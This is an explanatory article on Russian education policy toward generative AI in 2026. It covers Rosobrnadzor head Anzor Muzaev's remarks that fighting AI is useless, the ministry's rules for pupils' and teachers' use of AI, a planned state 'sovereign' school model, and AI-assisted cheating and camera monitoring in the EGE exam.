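# The head of Russia's school regulator on why fighting AI in schools is pointless

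## What did Muzaev say, and what does his agency control?

Anzor Muzaev heads Rosobrnadzor, Russia's Federal Service for Supervision in Education and Science, which oversees the country's schools and universities and runs its state exams. On 29 October 2026, on a working trip to the Arctic port of Murmansk, he told journalists that it was useless to fight artificial intelligence and that "we" could not ban it in any case. He said children should learn to use it as a helper instead of letting it do their work. He was referring to generative AI, which includes chatbots and other software that writes text, solves problems or makes images on request. A pupil can paste in an essay question or an equation and copy out the answer, and a teacher who sees only the finished page may struggle to tell.

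The day before Muzaev made his AI remarks, the local outlet Severpost announced in *В Мурманск прибывает руководитель Рособрнадзора* (2026) that he would come to Murmansk for an enlarged board meeting of the regional education ministry, on the results of the 2025/26 state exams and the tasks for the new school year. About two hours before its AI item, RIA Novosti published *В Рособрнадзоре призвали не нацеливать школьников только на ЕГЭ* (2026), in which he complained that some families steer children in their last school years towards a handful of exam subjects, and called this a big mistake. His AI remarks were also comments to the press, and came with no draft order or policy paper.

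### The wording

RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, first reported Muzaev's remarks in *В Рособрнадзоре заявили, что бороться с ИИ бессмысленно* (2026), which is four short paragraphs long. Life.ru, a news site that declares funding from Russia's digital ministry, repeated them the next morning in *Глава Рособрнадзора Музаев назвал бессмысленной борьбу с ИИ в школах* (2026) and added no new quotes from him. Both items are decent evidence of what he said, but neither outlet checked whether he was right.

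Muzaev called fighting AI *bespolezno*, "useless". The better-known "pointless" (*bessmyslenno*) is the news agency's paraphrase, which it used in its opening sentence and in one of its two headlines; the other headline has "useless". The difference matters because "pointless" can imply not only that the fight will fail, but also that winning would not be worth much, and nothing in his quoted words suggests that.

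News outlets also changed the scope of the remark. In the quotation, Muzaev mentions artificial intelligence and children but no type of institution. RIA Novosti added the phrase "educational institutions", which includes colleges and universities. Life.ru kept that phrase in its text but referred only to schools in its headline. The broader reading fits his job better, since his agency also supervises universities.

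The news agency printed an ellipsis after "in any case" and another after "teach children". In Russian, an ellipsis can mark either a pause or a cut, so a reader cannot tell whether words are missing. Between the two ellipses, Muzaev says that there is "probably" no need to wait and watch. Life.ru cut the opening of that sentence and marked the cut, but it dropped the second ellipsis and joined the text on either side without marking the change. Its version therefore sounds firmer than the agency's.

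### The claims

Muzaev made, or the two outlets credited him with, five separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

He began by saying that "we" will not manage to forbid this in any case. He did not say who "we" are or exactly what "this" is, and both affect how plausible the claim is. A ban could be a national block on chatbots, a school rule against phones in class, a teacher's rule against AI in homework or a search at the door of an exam hall, and some of these are much easier to enforce than others. Taken literally, "in any case" means that none of them can succeed, which would be an odd thing for the head of an exam agency to believe.

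Muzaev would instead teach children to turn to AI "as a helper, as a tool", and not as a replacement for work that the pupil must, in his phrase, strain and do alone. As a helper, AI can explain, ask questions or check answers while the pupil still does the work. For example, a pupil who gets an equation wrong might ask a chatbot where the mistake lies. If the pupil asks for the solution and copies it, the same chatbot has replaced the pupil's work.

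This recommendation implies that the first use helps pupils learn and the second harms their learning. Researchers can test that with a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that later differences can be credited to the treatment. They usually report the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, as a common unit for learning gains. If the standard deviation on a test is 15 points, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points.

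Muzaev did not address the tension between his claim that a ban cannot work and his claim that AI should be a helper, at least in his published remarks. If adults cannot stop pupils from using AI, it is not obvious that they can stop pupils from using it badly. The advice works only if a child who knows the difference between help and replacement also acts on it at home, unsupervised and with a deadline the next morning. He may well think that persuasion can succeed where a ban would fail, but that is a claim about how children behave and needs its own evidence.

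Muzaev's third claim compares AI in schools to the arrival of computers. According to RIA Novosti, he recalled that many people had been sceptical of computers in educational institutions and had predicted a fall in standards, but that standards had not fallen. RIA Novosti paraphrases this claim rather than quoting him, and gives no dates, figures or studies. The argument assumes both that computers did not harm standards and that a chatbot resembles a classroom computer in the respects that matter.

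RIA Novosti and Life.ru also reported that some countries are moving from tests to oral examinations, which leave less room for AI. Life.ru attributed this point to Muzaev, while RIA Novosti stated it without attribution, directly after the sentence on computers. Neither outlet named a country. The point is in tension with the opening one, because switching to oral exams to keep AI out is a way of fighting AI without banning it.

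Last, he said that all of humanity was trying to solve the problem, and that he would like Russia to be "the very first" to overcome it, and to do so well. Life.ru turned this wish into an obligation, reporting that Russia must be one of the first countries to find an effective approach. Neither version included a programme, a budget or a date.

### What Rosobrnadzor may decide

The Russian government created Rosobrnadzor in 2004, and the agency reports directly to it. Its main tools are licences, which institutions need before they may teach, and state accreditation, which lets them issue diplomas that the state recognises. Slides from a June 2023 presentation (Muzaev, 2023) show that the agency had simplified both procedures. It now decides on a licence in five working days, down from 45, and asks applicants for two documents instead of eight. A single check of the paperwork has replaced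 a paperwork check and a visit. Accreditation no longer expires, whereas schools previously had to renew it every twelve years, and universities and colleges every six.

According to the same slides, Rosobrnadzor grants accreditation, but two ministries approve the indicators it uses by order. There are seven indicators for schools, four for vocational colleges and six for universities. The ministries are the Ministry of Education, which is responsible for schools, and the Ministry of Science and Higher Education. So Muzaev could not make a school's handling of AI count towards its accreditation by himself, because the Ministry of Education would have to write the indicator.

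The Ministry of Education, rather than Rosobrnadzor, is responsible for what pupils study and what guidance teachers get about it. The ministry issued the September 2026 recommendations on how teachers and pupils may use AI in school. Its minister, Sergei Kravtsov, ran Rosobrnadzor from August 2013 until he became minister in January 2020. Muzaev, who had long been one of the agency's deputy heads, took over that year.

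Rosobrnadzor controls schools most strongly through the exam system, above all the EGE, the Unified State Exam. Pupils take it in separate subjects at the end of secondary school, and universities use the scores to choose whom to admit. Because the results determine both whether pupils complete school and where they can study next, families have a strong reason to prepare and some pupils have a strong reason to cheat. In 2026 the main exam period began on 1 June and ended with the "presidential days", when anyone could retake one subject of their choice. Younger pupils take a separate state exam, the OGE, at the end of ninth grade. Muzaev told parents at a meeting on 17 November that his agency had no plans to abolish either exam, as Infox.ru's *Музаев* (2026) reported.

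The Moscow Times' *New Education Watchdog Chief Selected* (2013) reports that Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev fired the agency's then head, Ivan Muravyov, after less than a year in the post, following a series of cheating scandals in that summer's EGE. Kravtsov replaced him. The head of Rosobrnadzor can be relaxed about chatbots in homework, which is mostly another ministry's responsibility, but much less so about chatbots in the exam hall.

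Given this division of powers, Muzaev's remark in Murmansk could not have changed much, and it changed no rules. RIA Novosti and Life.ru reported no order, draft or instruction to schools. Any school rules on AI in force on 28 October still applied on 30 October.

### How his position moved through 2026

Muzaev had been moving towards his October position for months. In early June, he said at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that schools should come up with homework that AI will not do in the child's place, with more practical tasks and projects, as RT's *Музаев* (2026) reported. The proposal is based on the assumption that pupils will try to have AI do their homework, and it makes whoever sets the task responsible for responding.

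At a press conference on the EGE retakes on 17 July, he went further and called AI "probably" the "biggest challenge" now facing education at every level, according to RIA Novosti's *Музаев назвал самый большой вызов для системы образования* (2026). He argued that children and adults already use AI actively, so a ban would be, in the agency's paraphrase, a radical and wrong decision. He said the education system's task was to learn to use AI for the good of education and to teach others to do so.

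Muzaev gave the same advice in July and October, but for different reasons. In July he said a ban would be wrong, and by October he was saying it was impossible. The October claim is bolder and easier to refute, since one school or country that kept pupils off AI for some purpose would count against it. Such an example would hardly weaken the July claim, because a ban can work and still be a mistake. His July reason, that everybody already uses the technology, lends some support to both claims but proves neither, since many widespread habits are still forbidden in particular places.

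At the same July press conference, Muzaev said that a large number of people had tried to use AI in the EGE, the first such attempts, and that his agency had caught them and annulled their papers, according to RIA Novosti's *Музаев рассказал о попытках использования ИИ для сдачи ЕГЭ* (2026). He did not suggest there that the effort was useless. In November, three weeks after Murmansk, Rosobrnadzor proposed that universities hold exams in rooms without a phone signal because many students cheat with devices and AI, according to Moskva 24's *Рособрнадзор предложил создать комнаты без связи для проведения экзаменов в вузах* (2026). Muzaev therefore probably meant his October remark more narrowly than he worded it. He seems to think the fight against AI cannot be won where pupils work unsupervised but is worth having where an examiner can control the room, though he does not say so in any of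 these reports.

On 17 November Muzaev predicted that over the next few years AI would shift assessment at all levels, including the EGE, towards oral and practical work, according to Govorit Moskva's *Рособрнадзор рассказал об эксперименте по проверке домашних заданий с помощью ИИ* (2026). In the same item he described a trial in which AI helps to mark homework and tests while the teacher keeps the final say over the grade, so he evidently wants AI to help teachers as well as children. A week later he was more cautious about oral exams, ruling out new ones in the coming years in any subject except history, according to RIA Novosti's *Рособрнадзор не планирует расширять перечень устных экзаменов* (2026). The agency is testing an oral part of the history exam on at least four thousand ninth-graders before introducing it in 2028.

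## What may Russian pupils do with AI under the current rules?

Russian pupils in fifth grade and above may use generative AI for schoolwork if their teacher permits it. Younger children may not use it on their own, and nobody may use it in an exam. The Ministry of Education set out these limits in its September 2026 recommendations, about six weeks before Muzaev spoke in Murmansk. The ministry also wants schools to prefer Russian AI systems and has promised them a new one, the sovereign neural network.

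### The document and its legal force

The ministry's document gives school staff methodological recommendations on using AI in their professional work, so pupils learn the rules that apply to them from their teachers. Uchitelskaya Gazeta, a newspaper for teachers, reported in *ИИ в школе* (2026) on 15 September that the ministry had sent the document to the regions. Regional and local authorities run most Russian schools and usually pass ministry guidance on to them.

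The methodological recommendations have little legal force. They are advice rather than a binding ministry order, so a school does not break the law merely by departing from them. Kravtsov similarly presented them as guidance, saying that teachers needed reference points on AI and that the ministry was emphasizing the right things, according to *Критическое мышление, безопасность, ответственность* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper.

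The wording that reached the public is often stricter than that. On 26 September the ministry's press service told RIA Novosti that it did "not recommend" that teachers upload information about pupils to AI services. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in a list published the same morning, wrote that teachers "must not" do it. The press service also said in its statement that a teacher has no right to pass off AI text as original work in a competition. A teacher who reads only the news could easily take the whole document for a set of binding prohibitions.

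Rossiyskaya Gazeta, RIA Novosti and the radio station Govorit Moskva reported no penalty for ignoring the recommendations and named no body that would check on schools. Daily enforcement therefore falls to the teacher, who gives or refuses permission to use AI, judges suspected misuse and decides the mark. A school can also write the limits into its internal rules, which Russian law obliges pupils to follow. Rosobrnadzor inspects schools against binding requirements, so its inspectors would have little to cite if a school ignored the recommendations.

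Two of the limits are also backed by binding law or rules. Rosobrnadzor enforces binding rules for the state exams, and Russia's personal data law applies to schools whatever the ministry recommends.

### What each age group may do

News outlets disagreed about how strict the rule is for grades 1 to 4, whose pupils are roughly seven to ten years old. Lenta.ru reported in *Минпросвещения России дало рекомендации по использованию ИИ в школах* (2026) that pupils below fifth grade should not use AI at all. Olga Khlytina, who directs an institute for history and social education at a teacher-training university, also described a flat ban in comments to the state news agency TASS, which Regions.ru summarised in *ИИ в школе* (2026). Most later accounts describe a narrower rule. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, these pupils do not use AI independently, "only with the help of the teacher". This reading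 is likelier because Uchitelskaya Gazeta and Govorit Moskva also use the word "independently". Under it, a third-grade teacher could show a chatbot's answer on the classroom screen and discuss it, but could not tell the children to question the chatbot at home.

In grades 5 to 9, up to the age of about fifteen, the teacher may allow AI for a set list of purposes. The fullest account is in *Нейросети заходят в российские школы по новым правилам* (2026) by SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity news site. With permission, pupils may use AI to search for information and do a first sorting of it, get extra explanations of difficult concepts, turn material into pictures or diagrams, build models and test hypotheses. On a plain reading of the rules, a pupil in these grades whose teacher has never mentioned AI does not have permission to use it.

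Pupils in grades 10 and 11 may do all of that and also use AI in projects and research. The uses SecurityLab lists are analysing large data sets, automating calculations, building predictive models and preparing visual material. For instance, a tenth-grader studying air quality in her town could have AI process several years of measurements and chart them.

Some limits apply at every age. Pupils may not use AI in the tests that decide whether they move up a year, in final exams, or in any other task that requires them to show their own knowledge and skills. Life.ru also lists ordinary classroom tests. Pupils may not hand in a text, solution, presentation or project that AI produced entirely and call it their own. They may not give AI services confidential information, and they must follow any rules the teacher sets.

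According to SecurityLab, teachers may also forbid AI in tasks that call for analysis, argument or creative thinking if it would prevent them from checking what the pupil can do alone. Khlytina said that this covers homework as well as lessons. Much of the work schools set in literature, history and social studies is meant to practise those skills, so a strict teacher could forbid AI for most written work in the humanities and still follow the recommendations.

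### What the ministry asks of teachers

Teachers have much more freedom than pupils. They may have AI draft lesson notes, exercises, tests, slides, diagrams and videos, and adapt them for weaker pupils or for children with disabilities. They may also use it to analyse results, spot early when a child is falling behind, and fill in electronic registers and reports. Rossiyskaya Gazeta also mentions simulating conflicts and preparing advice on resolving them. Khlytina said the document lists possible uses for each school subject, including, in literature, making portraits of characters and having AI read passages aloud as a model for expressive reading.

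One suggested classroom exercise illustrates what the ministry means by AI as a helper. The teacher shows the class a neural network's answer and asks pupils to find the mistake, check the arguments and justify the right solution themselves.

In return, teachers have to check everything that AI makes for a lesson. The facts must be right, and the material must fit the state educational standards and the syllabus, be sound as teaching and suit the children's age. Khlytina added that it must also accord with Russia's "spiritual and moral values". The ministry does not want anyone to treat AI output as unconditionally reliable, and it leaves the final decision and responsibility for the consequences with the teacher.

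The labelling rule applies to teachers' own writing. If they use AI text in competition entries, publications or papers submitted for professional assessment, they must rework it themselves, disclose that they used AI and name the technology. Before a class starts using AI, the teacher should explain the rules and risks to pupils. Teachers should also tell parents, for example at a parents' meeting, that the school uses AI and why.

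This is a lot to ask of teachers, who may know less about chatbots than their pupils do. The state plans to train 250,000 teachers in AI by the end of 2026, according to SecurityLab. They will learn how language models work and how to use them to prepare lessons, slides and individual tasks. The recommendations reached schools at the start of the autumn, so some teachers will have had to apply them before finishing the training.

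The most detailed limits concern personal data. The ministry wants teachers to keep information about pupils, parents and staff out of AI services, along with marks, character references, pupils' work, school orders and internal memos. But Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that a teacher may upload data that could identify a child if the parents have given separate consent that spells out the risks. If the service runs on an outside company's servers, the information must be anonymous, according to Govorit Moskva.

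Teachers may use AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, but the inclusion of pupils' work in that list makes this difficult because most detectors require uploading the text to somebody else's server. A teacher who wants a chatbot's opinion on a pile of essays has the same problem. Removing the names first is probably enough to satisfy the anonymity rule, although a personal essay can identify its writer without a name. The ministry also warns that detectors make too many mistakes for a result to count as unconditional proof, and it tells teachers to judge from the work itself and the circumstances in which the pupil did it.

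### A seventh-grade history essay

Suppose a seventh-grade teacher sets a homework essay on the causes of the Time of Troubles, the crisis that followed the end of Russia's ruling dynasty in 1598. One pupil, Dasha, is thirteen and has a chatbot on her phone.

Dasha first needs to know whether her teacher allows AI for this task. The teacher may well say no, since an essay on causes is an exercise in analysis and argument. If the teacher rules out AI altogether, Dasha may not use a chatbot even to look up a date.

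If the teacher allows AI for background work, Dasha can ask it to find material on the famine of 1601 to 1603, explain what a boyar was and draw a timeline. She can also test a hypothesis, such as that the crisis would have come even without the famine, by asking for evidence on each side. She should check the answers against her textbook and not type in private information about herself or her classmates.

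A pupil who pastes an essay question into a chatbot and hands in the answer breaks the rule against wholly AI-made work. The rules are less clear if she asks for an outline, has the chatbot rewrite two weak paragraphs or lets it draft half the essay. The permitted uses for her age do not include outlining, editing or drafting, so a strict teacher could say that she went beyond what is allowed. But the prohibition covers only work that AI produced entirely, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta's list of limits for pupils doesn't require them to declare partial help, so another teacher could accept it. Both readings are reasonable, and a teacher who tells the class only that they may "use AI" leaves the most common cases undecided.

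If the finished essay seems too good, the teacher can remove Dasha's name and run the text through a detector. A high score would not prove that AI wrote it, so the teacher could also compare the essay with what Dasha writes in class, or ask her to explain why she thinks the famine mattered. The teacher would then have to decide on the mark.

How pupils may use AI depends on the setting and their grade. If the teacher had set the same question as a test in class, Dasha could not have used AI at all. A fourth-grader could not have used it alone at home. A tenth-grader who turned the question into a research project could, with permission, have used AI to analyse grain prices from the period and draw the charts.

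### The sovereign neural network

The ministry has more say over which AI systems schools recommend than over how a pupil like Dasha uses AI. Its recommendations give priority to services built on Russian models and to those within the state's educational platforms. Giving these services priority does not ban others, and neither Rossiyskaya Gazeta nor SecurityLab reported any rule that forbids pupils to use a foreign chatbot. SecurityLab reported that in early September the government was also considering an advantage for Russian models in schools, nurseries, public administration and other sensitive fields.

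Officials distinguish between "sovereign" and "national" models. The requirements for developing them differ, but SecurityLab reports that both must process requests and store data in Russia. A law on AI that came into force in July 2026 defines a sovereign model as a large general-purpose model fully controlled by Russian companies or other legal entities, according to *Суверенную нейросеть для школ планируют представить до конца учебного года* (2026) on Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site. Such a model must have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), a low threshold that some models running on phones exceed. It must also comply fully with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values".

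On 11 November Kravtsov told journalists that he thought the ministry would present the first sovereign network for education before the end of the school year (late May 2027), and perhaps sooner. That presentation would be for the press. Schools would get the network only after trials and a separate decision, and he gave no date for that.

A large team of scientists, engineers and teachers is building the system with Sber and other leading Russian companies, Kommersant, a privately owned business daily, reported in *Нейросеть вызовут к доске* (2026). Sber, Russia's biggest bank, is state-controlled and develops its own AI models. Vesti reported that the bank has spoken of plans for a family of sovereign models, but neither outlet reported whether the school network will be one of them, what it will cost or which other companies are involved.

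Kravtsov wants the network to assist teachers and to support pupils who have fallen behind or who have good reason to study at home. He described it as a protected system, safe for children, which the ministry would recommend as a supplement to ordinary teaching. He wants it to develop critical thinking instead of just handing out answers, and he expects it to lead teachers and pupils to talk to each other more. He did not explain how. It might do so by freeing teachers from paperwork, but pupils might equally ask the chatbot the questions they used to ask in class.

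He also said that the system would contain only proven methods and reliable information. That is hard to ensure, because a language model composes each reply afresh and can misstate a correct source. Training the model on approved textbooks, or making it look up passages in them before it answers, usually reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. The ministry's warning to teachers that they cannot take AI output as unconditionally reliable would therefore apply to this network too.

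Kravtsov said the ministry will try out the network and check that its information is accurate before deciding whether to introduce it. Vesti and Kommersant did not report how many schools will take part, how long the trial will last, what the pass mark is or whether there will be an outside evaluator. Checking accuracy also won't show whether pupils who use the network learn more than pupils who don't, which is more important. A network that is always right could still write Dasha's essay for her. To measure learning, the ministry would need to compare similar classes with and without the network, ideally in a randomised trial.

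Kravtsov said that nothing like this product exists anywhere in the world. Kommersant reported this without challenging it, although the same article ends by noting that the United States, Australia, China and Israel have had national programmes to bring AI into schools since last year. These examples do not refute him, because a national programme does not have to include a purpose-built state model, but he offered no comparison to support his claim.

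### Foreign models, children's data and control of content

Kravtsov made his fullest case against foreign AI in an interview with Vesti on 20 November. He said that practically all pupils use AI to some extent. When he and German Gref, the head of Sber, gave an open lesson to children from grades 5 to 7, nearly all of them said they used AI, mostly what Kravtsov called "the American model", which he did not name. The two men also asked whether the children understood the consequences, and Kravtsov said they did not. He warned that personal data leaks through foreign models and that somebody could use it to harm the children once they grow up.

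This is weak evidence of what Russian pupils use, because it comes from one group of children answering a minister and a bank chairman in public. Gref is also hardly neutral about the need to replace the American system, since his bank is helping to build the replacement.

The worry about data is more solid in principle, though Kravtsov cited no case of a Russian pupil harmed this way. Children tell chatbots about their families, health and quarrels, and the company that runs the chatbot may keep those conversations. Russian courts and regulators have little power over a company in California. Storing the data in Russia would put it under their jurisdiction, but it would also make it easier for the Russian authorities to obtain, and a Russian company can leak data too. Kravtsov called the network protected, but in the two reports of his announcement he did not explain what it would record,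 how long it would keep the records or who could read them. Parents would need to know all of this to judge whether it was safer than what their children use now.

Other risks have little to do with where the servers are. In October, Infox.ru published warnings from the cybersecurity specialist Bederov about data leaks, manipulation, copying and a decline in critical thinking. A pupil can copy from a Russian chatbot as easily as from an American one, so changing the supplier will not by itself resolve Kravtsov's complaint that many pupils take ready-made answers instead of doing their homework.

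Public debate about who will control the content has hardly begun. Vesti and Kommersant quoted only the minister on the plan, and no teachers, parents, historians or independent AI specialists. Under the legal definition, a model must conform to official values to be called sovereign, so somebody will have to decide what those values require when a child asks about Stalin's terror or the war in Ukraine. Kravtsov did not say who would choose the "verified" information or whether anyone outside government could inspect the choice.

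The Russian state already decides which textbooks schools may use, so a network that repeats the approved textbook adds little to its control over lessons. It would add more if it displaced the open chatbots that pupils now consult at home, which can give answers that differ from the textbook. Omissions would also be harder to notice. A parent can read a history textbook in a few evenings and see what is missing, but a chatbot gives every child a different reply, and only the operator sees them all. How much this matters depends on whether the ministry only recommends its network or also restricts the alternatives. So far it has announced only a recommendation.

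### Where Muzaev follows the ministry and where he goes further

Muzaev's main advice in Murmansk, to use AI as a helper and not a replacement, was already policy. A month earlier, the ministry had said in a press statement quoted by Life.ru that digital technology should help pupils understand the material more deeply, not do their tasks for them. To teach this in schools, the ministry had also arranged an extracurricular course for grades 5 to 11, "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security". It was due to start in the second school quarter, which usually begins in November. Vesti reported that it would cover what AI can do, as well as fraud, cyberattacks, the misuse of personal data and attempts to draw children into what Kravtsov called destructive activity.

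Muzaev went further and said that nobody could ban AI. The ministry does not propose a general ban, but its recommendations rely on narrower ones, which would be pointless if bans never worked. But these bans do not need to work perfectly. A teacher can keep a class of eight-year-olds off chatbots during lessons even if some of them use one at home, and that may be enough to justify the rule.

Muzaev was also less worried than Kravtsov, the minister. Muzaev recalled that standards had survived the arrival of computers. Kravtsov warned on 26 November that uncontrolled and chaotic use of AI leads to the "degradation" of the education system, RIA Novosti reported. He said pupils use it to skip homework and copy tests, but that quality rises when teachers have a sound educational reason for using AI alongside ordinary teaching. In the Vesti interview he claimed that education was already getting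 worse in countries that do not regulate AI, but he named none of them. Both men could be right, because Muzaev was talking about children who have learned to use AI well and Kravtsov was mostly warning about children who have not. Kravtsov's emphasis leads more naturally to rules.

Muzaev spoke of children in general, while the ministry's recommendations allow a child to use AI independently only from fifth grade, and only with permission. His published remarks in Murmansk also did not mention foreign models or personal data, which are Kravtsov's main reasons for wanting a Russian system.

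## Why does Rosobrnadzor still keep AI out of state exams?

Rosobrnadzor keeps AI out of the EGE because the exam is supposed to show what a candidate can do alone, and because the agency can control an exam room far better than parents can control how homework is done. A candidate who gets answers from a chatbot may also take a university place from someone who did not, while pupils who copy their homework mostly harm themselves.

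### What happens in the exam room

Pupils may not use AI in the EGE, but examiners seldom need to prove that anyone did, because the rules ban having certain items during the exam. *Памятка о правилах проведения ГИА-11/ЕГЭ на территории Белгородской области в 2026 году*, a memo for candidates and parents in the Belgorod region, lists phones and other communication devices, cameras, audio equipment, computers, reference materials and written notes. The ban applies from when candidates enter the building until the exam ends. Rosobrnadzor's own booklet, *Миф о ЕГЭ* ("A Myth about the EGE"), stresses that merely having such an item is an offence, so finding a phone is enough to establish a breach.

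Candidates leave their belongings outside and pass a metal detector. According to the Belgorod memo, exam sites there also have equipment that jams mobile signals. In 2026 Rosobrnadzor barred staff from touching candidates or their things, as business-magazine.online's *Russian Education Watchdog Bans Student Searches at 2026 National Exams* (2026) reported. If the detector sounds, staff ask the candidate to hand over whatever set it off, and a candidate who refuses does not sit the exam that day.

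Staff remove anyone who breaks the rules during the exam and write a report for the regional exam commission, whose chair can annul the result. The offence also carries an administrative fine. Reviewers can go through the recordings until 1 March of the following year. If they find cheating, the commission can still annul the score, even though the student may by then be halfway through the first year of university.

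Muzaev has said that candidates removed from the exam cannot retake it for a year. According to the Belgorod memo, that applies to optional subjects, such as physics or history, but the chair of the commission may let a pupil caught in a compulsory subject sit Russian or basic-level mathematics from 1 September. A pass can still earn the pupil a school certificate. It helps much less with university entrance, because universities do not accept basic mathematics as an entrance exam and admit most students in the summer.

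### The 2026 removals and the AI case

Examiners removed 917 people from the EGE in 2026, against 915 the year before, according to RIA Novosti's *Музаев назвал число учеников, удаленных с ЕГЭ-2026 без права пересдачи* (2026). Most of them had communication devices or crib sheets. An AI-written summary at the top of the agency's page gives 217, but the headline and the quote from Muzaev both give 917. Several hundred thousand people take the EGE each year, so examiners remove well under 1% of them.

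In November Muzaev told his agency's public council that a systematic approach to cheating was already bringing results, Vesti reported. Two almost identical totals for removals are poor evidence for that, because the total depends on how many people cheat and how many of them get caught. Both could have changed a lot while the total barely changed.

The first recorded attempt to use AI in the exams was most likely one firm's scheme, with a large number of candidates as its customers. Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted Muzaev at his press conference on 17 July as calling it a "single case", but he also said that more than one person took part and that adults were behind it. They had set up a firm that dealt in micro-earpieces, tiny receivers worn in the ear, together with a specially made AI app. RT's *Рособрнадзор зафиксировал попытки школьников применить ИИ при сдаче ЕГЭ-2026* (2026) similarly reports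 that a group of pupils used the services of one firm. This would explain why RIA Novosti, reporting on the same press conference, wrote in its headline that a large number of candidates had tried to use AI.

RIA Novosti did not mention the firm, so its readers could imagine that many pupils had the same idea independently, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta omitted the words "large number", which left its readers free to imagine two or three. None of the three outlets gave a count, named the firm, mentioned a prosecution or explained how the agency uncovered the scheme. It is also unclear whether these pupils are among the 917.

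Students may have used AI in the EGE without being caught before the first recorded attempt in 2026, since chatbots had been widely available for the previous three exam seasons. The annual number of removals doesn't measure AI cheating either. Kommersant reported Muzaev as saying in November that about a thousand people a year are removed from the exam for trying to use banned communication devices and AI. Vesti and Govorit Moskva reported the same remark without AI in it, which fits better with his statement in July that nobody had recorded an AI attempt before 2026.

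### The proposed ban on micro-earpieces

Muzaev responded to the case at the July press conference by saying that Rosobrnadzor would look into banning the sale of micro-earpieces, whose advertisements he described as bait for school-leavers. That evening the radio station Business FM reported that the agency would work on the idea with the security services, and asked whether a ban would stop cheating.

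Four months later the ban was still under discussion. On 18 November Muzaev told the public council that his agency and the digital ministry were considering a ban on selling the devices on online marketplaces, modelled on restrictions for other devices, Kommersant reported. He likened the devices to spy equipment. The plan had apparently narrowed from the trade in general to marketplaces. Kommersant, Vesti and Govorit Moskva did not report a draft law or a date. Rosobrnadzor has also asked Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, to block websites and Telegram channels that offer pupils ready-made answers, according to Govorit Moskva.

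A marketplace ban would probably put off some pupils who buy on impulse after seeing an advertisement. It would do less to stop a firm like the one in July, which could sell to its customers directly. Muzaev also overstated his case when he said the devices have no lawful use, since actors and television presenters wear small earpieces to receive prompts. Still, he evidently thinks some of the equipment is worth fighting.

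### Cameras, flags and moderators

Rosobrnadzor also uses AI to catch cheats, through machine vision software that recognises objects and movements in video. This software has little in common with a chatbot. Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company that built the system, described this year's operation in a statement published by NIA Nizhny Novgorod, *Система видеонаблюдения «Ростелекома» за ЕГЭ-2026 обеспечила свыше 7 млн часов трансляций* (2026).

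Rostelecom installed more than 140,000 cameras for the exams, at least two in every room, and they record both video and sound. Most send live video to a portal called Smotri EGE ("Watch the EGE"), which officials and registered public observers can open. Sites in remote places record the exam and upload it afterwards.

The neural network then searches the video for crib sheets, communication devices and people taking test papers out of the room. When it detects something suspicious, it flags that moment. Nearly 15,000 human observers also watched the exams on the portal this year.

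A flag alone does not remove anybody from the exam. Human moderators approve or reject each one, according to www1.ru's *How AI catches cheaters on the USE, revealed by Rosobrnadzor* (2026), which cites Muzaev's comments to TASS. Approved flags go to educational institutions to act on, according to RIA Novosti's *Нейросеть выявила свыше трех тысяч нарушений на ЕГЭ-2026* (2026).

The AI covers much less of the exams than the number of cameras suggests. According to Rostelecom, it analyses live video from only 300 rooms, spread over 22 regions, with a daily check of recordings from another thousand or so. Candidates sat the exams in more than 66,000 rooms, though not all on the same day. In most rooms, human observers do the watching and the AI is a deterrent at best. Rosobrnadzor's booklet tells pupils that AI analyses the broadcast in real time, and a nervous candidate will probably take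 that to mean every broadcast. www1.ru's claim that the system is "almost impossible to deceive" is hard to believe, since most of the exam is never analysed by AI.

### What the 66% measures

Muzaev's figures show rapid growth in detected violations. The network identified 21 in 2020 and 137 in 2021, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Moderators confirmed 803 of its flags in 2025 and 2,037 of its 3,068 flags in 2026.

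Confirmed flags rose about two and a half times, from 803 in 2025 to 2,037 in 2026. The 2026 total of 3,068 also includes unconfirmed flags, so comparing it with 803 overstates the rise. The increase in confirmed flags doesn't necessarily mean more cheating or better software, because the network may have covered more rooms in 2026. Muzaev's figures and Rostelecom's statement don't include the number of rooms covered in 2025.

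Moderators accepted 2,037 of the network's 3,068 alarms, or 66.4%. Rostelecom calls this share the AI's "effectiveness" at detecting violations, and Rosobrnadzor repeated the claim on its official channel, according to the business news agency Prime. But the figure doesn't show how many violations the network misses. If ten people cheat in a building and the network raises three alarms, two of them correct, its "effectiveness" is two-thirds, although it has missed eight of the ten cheats. To estimate how many it misses, Rosobrnadzor could have people watch a random sample of full recordings and compare their findings with the network's. Neither Rosobrnadzor nor Rostelecom mentioned such a test in announcing these results.

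Moderators approved more than twice as many AI flags as there were removals, but one candidate who keeps looking at a crib sheet could account for several flags. RIA Novosti did not report how many of the 2,037 flags led to a removal, an annulled result or no action.

Rostelecom's totals allow a rough comparison with human observers. The portal recorded about 16,200 flags from all sources, and moderators approved about 11,100 of them. Excluding the AI's flags, moderators approved about 9,100 of 13,100, or 69%. If those flags came from people, the network's flags were about as reliable as theirs. However, the network supplied only 18% of the approved flags.

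That makes another of Muzaev's claims look doubtful. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he said in July that AI had recorded "more than 90 percent" of cases in 2025, and based this on the 803 confirmed flags. Dividing 803 by that year's 915 removals gives only 88%, and the first figure counts flags while the second counts people. He may have meant that moderators confirmed more than 90% of the network's flags that year. If so, its accuracy fell sharply in 2026.

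The human check matters a great deal at this level of accuracy. Trained moderators rejected 1,031 flags this year, about a third of the total. Without that check, the network could have removed candidates over those flags.

### Exams and homework

Whether Muzaev contradicts himself depends on how much exams differ from homework, and they differ a lot. An exam takes place in one building on a known morning, and staff control what pupils bring in. Pupils can do homework anywhere, over an evening or a week, on a device they may legitimately need for the task. Rosobrnadzor can put two cameras in an exam room for a few hours, but policing homework the same way would require cameras in children's bedrooms, which no parent should accept.

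Exams and homework also have different purposes. The EGE has to compare candidates, so any outside help spoils it, including the kind a good teacher would give. Homework exists mainly so that pupils learn, and AI may help them do so. An exam rule can therefore ban a whole class of devices, while a sensible homework rule has to separate good uses of AI from bad ones, which is much harder to enforce.

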